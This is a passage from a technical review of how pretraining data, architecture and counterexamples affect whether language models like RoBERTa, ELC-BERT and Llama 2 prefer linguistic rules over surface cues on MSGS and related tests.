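LBS = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct 1s and 0s, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong 1s and 0s. If half the test labels are 1 and the model answers 1 half the time, the formula reduces to twice the accuracy minus one. A model that follows the linguistic rule on 90% of test sentences then has a linguistic bias score (LBS) of 0.8, and one that follows the cue on 90% has −0.8. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models pretrained on small amounts of text, later used the same measure and included MSGS among its hidden tests, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

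A score near 0 is harder to interpret. The model may be guessing, following each rule about half the time, or answering 1 only if both features are present. No sentence in the disambiguating test has both features, so a model that requires both would always answer 0. The formula is then undefined, and software usually reports 0. MSGS helps with this by including another set of sentences where the two features agree but the templates are new. A model that does well on these has applied some rule to the new templates, but the result doesn't show which rule.

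### Thirteen models, 3,471 runs

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 of the 13 models themselves, on samples of English Wikipedia and of books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. The other model is RoBERTa-base. They trained 25 models with different settings at each of the three smaller data sizes, and ten at a billion words. At each size, they kept the three models with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about hidden words.

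They fine-tuned each model at three learning rates on the nine control tasks and the 20 ambiguous tasks, with four counterexample rates from 0% to 1% for each ambiguous task. That makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total. Only 780 of these runs use fully ambiguous data, with no counterexamples, and 60 of those are runs of RoBERTa-base.

| Words of pretraining text | Models | Parameters | Perplexity | Control tasks | Lean on fully ambiguous data |
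|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 45 million | 134–153 | Poor on adjectives and the control construction | Surface |
| 10 million | 3 | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | Poor on adjectives and the control construction | Surface |
| 100 million | 3 | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | Near ceiling on most features | Surface |
| 1 billion | 3 | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | Near ceiling on most features | Surface |
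| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | 1 | 125 million | not given | Near ceiling on most features | Linguistic, but often surface |

Models pretrained on 100 million words can detect all four linguistic features in unfamiliar sentences, but they usually follow the surface cue when both rules fit the fine-tuning data. A million words are enough to detect irregular verbs and the position of "-ing" verbs. RoBERTa-base is the only model that consistently leans toward the linguistic rules when the data is fully ambiguous, and it still follows the surface cue much of the time.

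Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes to a linguistic bias mainly by teaching models which features matter, and much less by teaching them to extract the features. They also observe that the first pretrained models to do very well on language tasks, such as BERT, were trained on about as much text as it takes for the bias to appear, and suggest that earlier language models may have disappointed because they were trained on less. BERT's 3.3 billion words lie between a billion and 30 billion, but the experiments include no model in that range, so this explanation is an untested guess.

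A model that prefers linguistic features on MSGS can still rely on shortcuts in other tasks. Warstadt and colleagues point out that models like RoBERTa-base still struggle with natural language inference. Deciding whether one sentence entails another requires combining syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect models to need more data to prefer such a complex feature than to prefer any of the four linguistic features in MSGS.

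### Strong and weak cues

The smaller models' overall preference for surface features is an average over cues with very different effects. When the cue was sentence length, most of the models followed the linguistic rule, even without counterexamples. When the cue was title case, models usually followed it over the linguistic features. The presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" were also strong cues, though weaker than title case. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the presence of "the".

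Extractability could explain this pattern. Title case changes almost every word in a sentence, so a classifier can detect it nearly anywhere. To detect length, it has to count the words and compare the total with a threshold, which is harder with RoBERTa because it splits many words into pieces. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran MSGS on a different set of models, found that length was generally the hardest surface feature to detect and morphology the easiest linguistic one. When a cue is hard to detect, models should more readily learn a competing feature instead, as they did in the experiments of Lovering and colleagues.

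A model's measured linguistic bias therefore depends on which features are compared. RoBERTa pretrained on 100 million words prefers most of the linguistic features to length but almost none of them to title case. If MSGS had left out length, the smaller models would appear even more biased towards surface rules, and if it had included more cues like length, they might appear to have a linguistic bias. The choice of linguistic features matters too, and MSGS represents all of morphology with one narrow task. Warstadt and colleagues say that MSGS covers too few features to support strong conclusions about which ones RoBERTa favours.

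### Is it the amount of text?

The comparison between one billion and 30 billion words is weak evidence about the effect of the amount of pretraining data. Only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and none on an amount in between, so the change might happen at two billion words or at 25 billion. Another RoBERTa pretrained on 30 billion words might also lean less towards linguistic rules, given how much models can vary by chance.

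RoBERTa-base's pretraining text was also more varied, with news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on different mixtures of text and concluded that including more diverse domains matters more than quantity alone. They measured what models know and did not test preferences between rules, but a wider range of text could plausibly affect those too.

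The training procedure also differed. Warstadt and colleagues used their own settings and stopped each of their 12 runs when performance on held-out text no longer improved, whereas another team pretrained RoBERTa-base. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the amount of distinct text and the training time can have separate effects. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, discuss experiments in which T5 models pretrained on about 500 million words did roughly as well on later tasks as those pretrained on 34 billion. All the T5 models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less text trained on the same text more times.

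The 12 smaller models give a cleaner comparison. All of them were pretrained on the same two sources in about the same proportions. Those trained on 10 million words or more also share an architecture, but the million-word models have fewer parameters, so the effect of less text can't be separated from the effect of model size for them. Two of the 100-million-word models have the same batch size and maximum number of steps as two of the billion-word models. None of the 12 prefers linguistic rules overall when the fine-tuning data is fully ambiguous. But the ones with more pretraining generally need fewer counterexamples to give up the cue, so RoBERTa-base is not the only evidence for the trend towards linguistic rules.

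The overall averages for small and large models do not cover quite the same tasks. When a model scored below 0.7 on a control task (about 85% accuracy on balanced data), the overall comparison left out its results for that feature at that learning rate. This is sensible, since a model can't prefer a feature it doesn't detect. But models pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words often fail the control tasks for adjectives and for the control construction, so their overall results come largely from the other two linguistic features. Results for individual pairs of features avoid this problem and show the same trend.

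### If features come early, why does preference come late?

The extractability account has no separate stage at which a model learns which features matter, so it needs another explanation for why a model that detects all four linguistic features after 100 million words of pretraining would still rely on the word "the" after a billion.

Other tests confirm that models learn grammar early in pretraining. Liu and colleagues reproduced RoBERTa's pretraining and saved about 62 versions of the model along the way. On a set of linguistic probes, 97% of the total improvement came within the first 20% of training. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) compared the 12 smaller RoBERTas on six sets of syntactic tests. On three of the six, models with less pretraining did at least as well as those with more.

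Zhang and colleagues also tested the models from the MSGS experiments on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by a small edit, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing gives 50%. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three models at each of the smaller sizes:

| Words of pretraining text | All of BLiMP | Irregular forms | Control and raising | Subject-verb agreement | Island effects |
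|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 50.6 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 92.2 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 62.0 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 66.5 |
| About 30 billion | 85.4 | 96.2 | 81.9 | 91.9 | 80.7 |
| People | 88.6 | 97.0 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

Irregular forms and the control construction (grouped here with raising predicates such as "likely") are close to two of the MSGS features. Accuracy on each rises by less than three points between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, the range where the models' preference on MSGS changes direction. Over that range, accuracy still improves a great deal only on the rules about islands, which forbid questions such as "Which is John fixing bikes?"

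A possible way out is that accuracy levels off before extractability does. Like probe accuracy, a score on a control task gives no indication of how many examples the model needed. With invented numbers, the story could go like this:

| Words of pretraining text | Cue, bits | Linguistic feature, bits | Relative extractability | Predicted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | Cue |
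| 100 million | 50 | 200 | 0.25 | Cue |
| 30 billion | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | Linguistic |

All three models might reach 99% accuracy when fine-tuned on the linguistic feature alone. Five-sixths of the drop in the feature's codelength happens before 100 million words of pretraining, but the cue stays easier to extract until the last row. Which one a model prefers depends on when the feature's codelength falls below the cue's, and that could be long after most of the improvement.

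More pretraining might also change the surface cue's codelength, by making the cue harder to extract or less useful to a classifier that already has access to other features. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a theoretical argument that learning to predict hidden words makes a model less dependent on single words that happen to correlate with the labels. That would be consistent with RoBERTa-base not relying on "the". But the smaller RoBERTas were also trained to predict hidden words, and they did rely on "the", so this training cannot be enough without a lot of text.

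### Description lengths for the same models

Zhang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Warstadt's, looked for such a delay. They used online coding to measure description length for the 12 smaller models, RoBERTa-base and three untrained networks on ten probing tasks, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and semantic roles. Because of the MSGS results, they expected description length to keep improving after ordinary probe scores levelled off.

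Both measures improved rapidly between 1 million and 10 million words of pretraining and changed little after 100 million. By their estimate, ordinary probes achieved 90% of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words, and on syntactic tasks with about 10 million. A late fivefold drop in bits, as in the invented example, therefore looks unlikely for the features they probed. Performance after fine-tuning on harder language tasks improved later. On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks they tried, it improved fastest above a billion words.

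Zhang and colleagues give a reason why their measurement may have missed a change. They split each codelength into two parts. The data codelength is the number of bits needed to encode the labels if the receiver already had the fully trained probe. The model codelength is the remainder, which reflects the difficulty of learning. If a feature takes 430 bits in total and the fully trained probe could encode its labels in 150, the model codelength is 280. Across the models, the data codelength varied far more than the model codelength. The total therefore mostly followed the trained probe's loss, which helps explain why its curve resembled the one for ordinary probing.

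The model codelength can't simply replace the total either, because it was generally lowest for untrained networks, from which a probe learns so little that there is almost nothing to send. On many tasks it began to fall after a certain amount of pretraining, as expected if features were becoming more accessible. But in the published version, Zhang and colleagues call the effect relatively small and inconsistent between tasks.

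Zhang and colleagues also froze the models when measuring description length, whereas fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's weights, as it did on MSGS. They suggest that measuring description length with full fine-tuning, as Lovering and colleagues did, might be more relevant, and they leave open the possibility that features keep becoming more accessible with more pretraining. In the first version of the paper, they added that a preference on MSGS requires a strong inductive bias, which "may not correspond straightforwardly to MDL".

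There is better evidence that codelength can keep falling after accuracy levels off, but it comes from BERT. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed BERT models on nine tasks at 58 points over two million steps of pretraining, with five random starts. Part-of-speech scores reached more than 90% of their final value within the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training, but the codelength for that task kept falling afterwards. Codelength also fell on pronoun reference and natural language inference while scores rose little.

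This shows that the proposed sequence is possible, though the late improvement is modest. Most tasks were already close to 90% of the way to their final codelength by somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Some of the later gain may also come from vocabulary. Nouns were the one part of speech that continued to improve, presumably because new ones keep appearing in the training data. Better knowledge of rare nouns would hardly help a model determine whether a main verb ends in "-ing". Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also used frozen models and calculated codelength differently, so their figures cannot supply what is missing from Zhang and colleagues' results.

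### The ratio nobody has measured

Neither study measured the codelength of a surface cue, which is needed to calculate relative extractability. The small improvements late in pretraining could be enough to change which feature a model prefers when the two features are already close in extractability, but far too small otherwise.

In the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, RoBERTa-base had about nine times as much pretraining text as BERT and far shorter codelengths for the target features, but nearly the same median ratio, because the cues were generally easier to extract as well. More pretraining can thus make linguistic features much more extractable without making them more extractable relative to the competing cues. The two models differ in other ways too, and the 20 feature pairs are not those of MSGS, but a shorter codelength for the linguistic feature would not by itself explain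 a change of preference.

No published study appears to have measured relative description length on MSGS itself. Lovering and colleagues describe the MSGS experiments as concurrent work and used their own sentences. The dataset and all 13 models needed for such a study are public. MSGS also has sentences with the linguistic feature and no cue, which were mostly missing from Lovering and colleagues' English data, so a researcher could measure both features directly. If the extractability account is right, the ratio should pass 1 at about the point where a model switches rules, with less pretraining for length and with more, if at all, for title case. If RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule on pairs where the cue was still far easier to extract, the model would have to have learned something in pretraining about which features matter that description length does not capture.

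## Do the kind of text and the architecture matter as well as the amount?

Architecture, training and the kind of text all seem to matter, sometimes more than a tenfold increase in the amount of text. Much of the evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, which capped the amount of text and let other things vary. In 2023, 31 teams pretrained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The cap reflects how little language people need, since children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. About 56% of the challenge's official dataset is transcribed or scripted speech, such as conversations with children and film subtitles.

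### Scores on six ambiguous tasks

The organisers tested the entries on six of the 20 ambiguous tasks in MSGS, with no counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Each task pairs one of three linguistic features (the control construction, a main verb in "-ing" or the presence of an adjective) with one of two cues (the presence of "the", or "the" coming before "a"). The six tasks leave out title case, usually the strongest cue, and sentence length, usually the weakest. The organisers also removed sentences with words that were rare in the 10-million-word corpus, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of Warstadt and colleagues.

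*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* breaks down the linguistic bias scores of 13 models by task, and 11 of them average below zero. These are seven of the 13, with each column naming the linguistic feature and then the cue:

| Model | Pretraining text | Control, "the" | Control, order | Main verb, "the" | Main verb, order | Adjective, "the" | Adjective, order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
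| OPT (baseline) | 10 million words | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.72 | −0.77 | 0.13 | −0.68 | −0.45 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| OPT (baseline) | 100 million words | 0.35 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.99 | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | −0.51 | −0.46 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.53 | 0.10 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
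| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.46 | −0.58 | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.36 | −0.57 | −0.37 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.93 | 0.23 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −0.19 | −0.74 | −0.24 |

More text usually raised the average score, but it didn't raise every score. ELC-BERT won both tracks restricted to the official text, yet its score on the first task fell from 0.02 to −0.51 when its text grew tenfold.

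The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on roughly 20,000 times as much text as the larger BabyLM models, but it still followed the surface cue in four of the six tasks. It strongly preferred the control construction to the word "the" but made little use of the main verb, while ELC-BERT did the reverse. This suggests that more text does not simply strengthen a general preference for linguistic rules, since Llama 2 did much worse than ELC-BERT on the main verb.

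The challenge's leaderboard has higher MSGS figures, including 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.26 for Llama 2. These appear to include five of the control tasks, which test whether a model can detect a feature, not whether it prefers that feature.

RoBERTa-base's average of −0.37 also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that this model tends to follow linguistic rules and usually ignores "the". The filtered sentences, the fine-tuning settings or chance could each explain the difference.

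### What ELC-BERT changes

In a standard transformer, the input to each layer is the sum of the outputs of all the layers before it, starting with the initial word vectors. Every earlier layer therefore counts equally. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

input to layer *n* = *α*₀*h*₀ + *α*₁*h*₁ + … + *α*ₙ₋₁*h*ₙ₋₁

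Here *h*₀ stands for the initial word vectors and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for the outputs of the layers. During pretraining, the model learns a separate set of weights *α* for each layer, and each set adds up to 1. At the start, the output of the layer immediately below has the largest weight. Charpentier and Samuel also removed a shortcut connection inside each layer.

In a variant that rescales all layer outputs to the same length, the first five layers learned to put extra weight on the initial word vectors, while layers six to ten relied mostly on the layers just below them. Charpentier and Samuel suggest that the early layers handle surface information and the later ones handle more linguistic features. They inferred this from the weights and did not test it by changing them.

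Apart from the new layer weights, ELC-BERT is the same as LTG-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to small corpora, so LTG-BERT is the right comparison for judging those weights. With both models pretrained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT averaged −0.26 over repeated fine-tuning runs and LTG-BERT averaged −0.42. The rescaled variant did better than both, at −0.13. Charpentier and Samuel's significance test favours ELC-BERT over LTG-BERT, but the runs repeat only the fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much the result would change with new pretraining runs.

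### How much is chance?

ELC-BERT's average of −0.26 over repeated runs is well below the 0.10 it earned in the challenge. Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned it nine times per task, with three random seeds at each of three learning rates:

| Linguistic feature and cue | Challenge score | Mean of nine runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, "the" | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.29 |
| Control, order | −0.46 | −0.81 | 0.10 |
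| Main verb, "the" | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Main verb, order | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Adjective, "the" | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Adjective, order | −0.53 | −0.57 | 0.03 |

Scores range from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.88 around a mean of −0.01 means that most runs ended close to one extreme or the other. The same pretrained model learned the main-verb rule almost perfectly in some runs and the rule about "the" almost perfectly in others. Part of this spread may come from the learning rates rather than the seeds.

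Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, criticises the official scoring for ignoring this variation and for using the same data for tuning and testing. His own entry, BootBERT, scored −0.22 in the challenge but averaged −0.68 over 15 runs per task. No model he compared preferred linguistic features overall.

Repeated runs also give a fairer picture of what ten times as much text does. The figures for BootBERT are Samuel's and the others are from Charpentier and Samuel:

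| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −0.64 | −0.44 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.01 |
| T5 | −0.68 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 | −0.42 | 0.01 |
| ELC-BERT | −0.45 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| BootBERT | −0.77 | −0.68 | 0.09 |

All six models moved in the expected direction, though two barely changed. The last three also used smaller networks at 10 million words, so not all of their change is due to the text. At 100 million words, LTG-BERT is 0.24 ahead of RoBERTa, which is more than any model gained from more text.

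That gap partly reflects longer training. The baselines went through their text 20 times, whereas ELC-BERT, with the same kind of backbone, went through the larger corpus more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times. By the end, it had processed about as many examples as BERT. "Amount of text" can mean the number of words in the corpus or the number processed during training, including repeats, and for these models the two numbers are very different.

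The Contextualizer, which has the highest average (0.24) in the challenge's breakdown, suggests that the way text is combined into training examples also matters. Its developers cut the text into chunks and combined each chunk with others from different contexts, 40 times over. This produced as many training examples as a corpus of 4 billion words, and it worked better than going through the same examples 40 times. But the average comes from the official scoring, without repeated runs.

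The training objective may matter as well. BootBERT has the same backbone as LTG-BERT, but besides predicting hidden words, it learns to match the internal vectors of a second network, a slowly updated copy of itself. When both models were trained on 100 million words, BootBERT scored higher on general language-understanding tasks (79.2 against 77.8) but much lower on MSGS (−0.68 against −0.43), which means it relied more on surface cues.

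### When a model cannot see the cue

Some models may appear to prefer a linguistic feature because they have trouble detecting the competing surface cue. LTG-BERT averaged 0.20 when the main verb competed with the order of "the" and "a". It scored only 0.50 on the control task for that word order, below the 0.7 that Warstadt and colleagues required for counting a result. It may therefore have followed the main verb because it couldn't reliably detect the word order.

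The rescaled version of ELC-BERT is a better case. It scored 0.99 on the word-order control task and 1.00 on the main verb, so it could detect both features almost perfectly. But it still followed the main verb, with an average score of 0.65. Its architecture, or how that architecture learned from the text, seems to have produced a real preference for the main verb.

### Pretraining with retrieval

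*More Room for Language* tests whether a model learns more grammar if it does not have to memorise facts. The experiment used about 400 million words from the most visited articles on English Wikipedia. While the model predicted hidden words in a passage, a second network gave it access to a paraphrase of the whole passage, to simulate a perfect search engine. The experimenters replaced this help with a simple linear layer before testing.

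The largest model (98 million parameters) averaged −0.47 across all 20 MSGS tasks without retrieval and −0.37 with it. Retrieval made little difference in the two smaller models. The gain in the large model is doubtful too, because adding the linear layer without retrieval raised the average to −0.40. The experimenters attributed that rise to the high variation in MSGS scores. If so, variation could also explain most of the 0.10 gain with retrieval.

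The released BERT, which they tested for reference, may be more informative. Its 3.3 billion words of pretraining text fall in the gap between one billion and 30 billion words that Warstadt and colleagues left open, and its average is −0.10. By cue, averaged over the four linguistic features, the scores are:

| Cue | 400 million words, no retrieval | With linear layer added | With retrieval | BERT |
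|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word is "the" | −0.95 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Contains "the" | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| "The" before "a" | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Title case | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.95 |

BERT relies much less than the other models on cues of middling strength, but it still uses title case over almost every linguistic feature, and length is no weaker a cue than in the other models. Extractability would explain this pattern if extra text makes linguistic features somewhat easier to extract, since that would change the outcome only where the two features were already fairly close in extractability. BERT also differs from the other models in architecture and was trained on books as well as Wikipedia, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of text.

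### Moving the right auxiliary

Linguists have long used a different ambiguous task, forming yes-no questions. A learner who hears "The dog can bark" and "Can the dog bark?" could conclude that English moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can bark is sleeping". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark is sleeping?", and moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Is the dog that can bark sleeping?"

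The first rule depends on word order and the second on sentence structure. The example is central to the argument that children need innate, language-specific constraints, because what they hear fits many possible grammars, yet they reliably settle on the right one.

Without pretraining, networks often learn the wrong rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained many kinds of sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one sentence into another, on ambiguous examples of this task and of a task that changes the tense of verbs. Every architectural choice they examined affected how the networks generalised, including some with no obvious connection to syntax. Only building the sentence's tree structure into the network consistently favoured the structural rule on both tasks.

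Pretraining can also lead a model to adopt structural rules, without a tree built into its architecture. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, fine-tuned BERT on four ambiguous tasks. It adopted the structural rule in three, including the one on auxiliaries, but not in the one on words like "ever" and "any". Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, found that T5 and three similar pretrained models used structural rules to form questions and passives in English and German, while models trained from scratch did not.

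*How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) then varied the architecture and the pretraining text. The number of layers mattered more than their width, and the total number of parameters did not explain the results. Models pretrained on simple language, such as speech addressed to children, came to prefer the structural rule after about a tenth as much text as models pretrained on Wikipedia or the web.

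More recent work suggests that the training objective may be enough to make a model favour structural rules, even without a large corpus. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on small artificial datasets that fitted both kinds of rule. Models trained to predict every word of a sequence consistently adopted structural rules, while those trained only to produce the transformed sentence, or to classify, often did not.

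### Does speech to children help?

Other experiments with speech to children have had less success. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews one in which Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent network on about 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children. When the rules for forming questions gave different results, the transformer followed the structural rule in only 26% of cases and the recurrent network in 15%.

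The two results may be compatible, because Mueller and Linzen found that depth matters, and Yedetore's transformer had only four layers and his recurrent network had two. Depth plausibly explains the difference in results, but this isn't established because the studies also trained their models differently.

A 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, which the review also covers, kept the architecture and the amount of text the same. They trained GPT-2 models either on Wikipedia or on a corpus made up of 75% transcribed speech. They then tested the models on sentence pairs like those in BLiMP, but for rules that feature in the debate about children (guessing gives 50%):

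| Words of pretraining text | Mostly speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 65% | 49% |
| 30 million | 64% | 58% |
| 50 million | 69% | 57% |

The kind of text made a larger difference here than the amount. The model did better after training on 10 million words of mostly speech than after training on 50 million words of Wikipedia. Models trained on either corpus hardly beat chance on question formation, however, so the advantage must come from other rules. One of these governs when "want to" can contract to "wanna", which is unlikely to appear often in an encyclopedia.

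On BLiMP itself, which covers a broader range of grammar, training on speech gave no advantage. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent effect across studies and take this as a sign that language models learn syntax differently from children. But BLiMP tests whether a model recognises grammatical sentences, and the choice of corpus could change which rule a model prefers without affecting that ability. There are few recent results on models' preferences, partly because the BabyLM organisers dropped MSGS after the first year.

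Recognising the right question can also be much easier than the GPT-2 results suggest. On a BabyLM test of auxiliary placement, ELC-BERT chose the correct question in 90.0% of pairs after pretraining on 10 million words and in 94.5% after 100 million. After pretraining on the same 100 million words, OPT scored 85.3%, T5 69.2% and RoBERTa 45.6%. RoBERTa had scored 71.7% after 10 million. The scoring method may partly explain this decline, because Samuel found that recalibrating the models' probabilities raised RoBERTa's average on the wider set of tests from 42.4% to 63.8%.

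### What the amount of text leaves open

More pretraining text usually moves a model towards linguistic rules, other things being equal. But the amount of text cannot explain why models trained on the same 100 million words differ so much, or why a model trained on trillions still relies on the word "the" instead.

Extractability could explain these differences, since an architecture or a corpus could make one linguistic feature easier to extract without helping another. Llama 2 and ELC-BERT could then have opposite preferences because different features are easy for each of them to extract. However, nobody appears to have measured description lengths for the BabyLM models, and their scores on the control tasks seem to be a poor substitute. With 100 million words of pretraining text, T5 detected the main verb perfectly (1.00) and the control construction less well (0.82). When each competed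 with "the", T5 ignored the main verb completely (−1.00) but scored −0.13 on the control construction. The second score is close enough to zero that T5 may have been guessing, but detection accuracy would still predict the opposite order. Description lengths for both features, and for "the" in each set of sentences, would show whether extractability can explain this case or whether T5 has a preference that extractability doesn't account for.

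## How much counterexample data overrides a surface cue?

A small number of counterexamples can often make a model adopt the linguistic rule when it would otherwise follow a surface cue. In MSGS, most RoBERTa models switched rules when between 10 and 100 of the 10,000 training sentences were counterexamples, and those with more pretraining needed fewer. In other experiments, models needed far more counterexamples, or stopped using the cue without adopting the target feature.

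### Ten to a hundred sentences

Warstadt and colleagues repeated each of their 20 ambiguous tasks after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples. This let them compare models that all follow the cue on fully ambiguous data, because a model with a stronger linguistic bias should need fewer counterexamples to change rules. Over all the tasks together, the change came at these rates:

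| Words of pretraining text | Counterexample rate at which the linguistic rule takes over | Sentences out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully | More than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway at 0% | – |

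The tested counterexample rates are too far apart to show exactly how much pretraining helps. The billion-word models were pretrained on a hundred times as much text as the 10-million-word models, but they may need almost as many counterexamples or only a tenth as many. The figures also combine strong cues such as title case with weak ones such as sentence length.

When title case competes with irregular past-tense verbs, the ambiguous data contains sentences like "The Cats Slept" (label 1) and "The cats meow" (label 0). The counterexamples are sentences like "The cats slept" (label 1) and "The Cats Meow" (label 0). RoBERTa-base adopted the verb rule with 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on a million words eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule, although they could detect irregular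 verbs when no other feature competed.

The ten sentences can't have taught RoBERTa-base what an irregular verb is, because the test uses different verbs. They could only have taught it which of two features to use. Fine-tuning went through the data five times in batches of 16, and at most 50 of the resulting 3,125 weight updates included a counterexample. The result for this pair of features comes from three runs of one model, so the number could differ somewhat with other runs.

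### From rates to counts

The same rate means very different numbers of examples in different studies:

| Training data | Examples | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences, Lovering and colleagues | 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| MSGS, Warstadt and colleagues | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Film-review prompts for GPT-2, Cruz and colleagues | 24,576 | 25 | 246 | 2,458 |
| Number sequences, Lovering and colleagues | 200,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
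| MNLI | 392,702 | 393 | 3,927 | 39,270 |

Lovering and colleagues' network learned the easiest number rule from 200 counterexamples, which they describe as "only a handful of examples". In their English data, the same proportion of counterexamples amounts to two.

The 2026 feature-strength study found that models respond to the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data, for both fine-tuning and probes. A likely reason is that examples a model already gets right contribute little to the loss. Suppose a model that follows the cue gives a probability of 99.9% to the correct label of each of 9,990 ambiguous sentences, and 1% to the correct label of each of ten counterexamples. The ambiguous sentences then contribute about 14 bits to the total loss and the counterexamples about 66, so the model can reduce its loss most by getting the counterexamples right. Doubling the ambiguous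 data would add only another 14 bits.

If the number of counterexamples matters rather than their share, their tiny share in MNLI doesn't explain why BERT fails to learn syntax from it. MNLI has roughly 250 pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, 25 times as many as RoBERTa-base needed to stop relying on title case. The target feature is probably much harder to extract in MNLI, and a separate negation cue can account for about half of those pairs.

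The share of counterexamples must still matter when it is large. Once Lovering and colleagues' cue-only counterexamples make up more than a third of the data, most sentences with the cue have the label 0, so the cue alone predicts 0 rather than 1. A model that first succeeds at a counterexample rate of 50% has therefore learned from data in which predicting 1 from the cue would usually be wrong.

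The feature-strength result comes from one set of passages. Researchers could test it on the older tasks by keeping the number of counterexamples fixed while varying the amount of ambiguous data. Jha and colleagues note that they couldn't separate the two explanations because their experiments always started from 200,000 ambiguous sequences.

### Two kinds of counterexample

The studies also differ in the kind of evidence they add. A counterexample can be cue-only (label 0) or target-only (label 1), and each kind rules out different rules:

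| Possible rule for label 1 | Do cue-only examples contradict it? | Do target-only examples contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is present | Yes | Yes |
| Both features are present | No | Yes |
| Either feature is present | Yes | No |
| The target feature is present | No | No |

Lovering and colleagues added just cue-only examples. They argue that the target feature rarely occurs without some cue in real datasets, and that earlier attempts to correct models also focused on evidence against the cue. MSGS adds both cue-only and target-only examples, so of the four rules in the table, only the target rule fits all the data. Ten counterexamples in MSGS are therefore more informative than ten in Lovering and colleagues' data, and a threshold from one study does not carry over to the other, even when expressed as a count.

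The feature-strength study tested how well models generalise when a whole kind of counterexample is missing. For example, suppose the training data is Spanish code and English prose. Language is the stronger feature, so a developer who wants a code detector could add a full set of Spanish prose, with the same label as the English prose. English code stays out of training and serves as the test. The rules "code" and "code in Spanish" both fit the training data, but they label English code differently.

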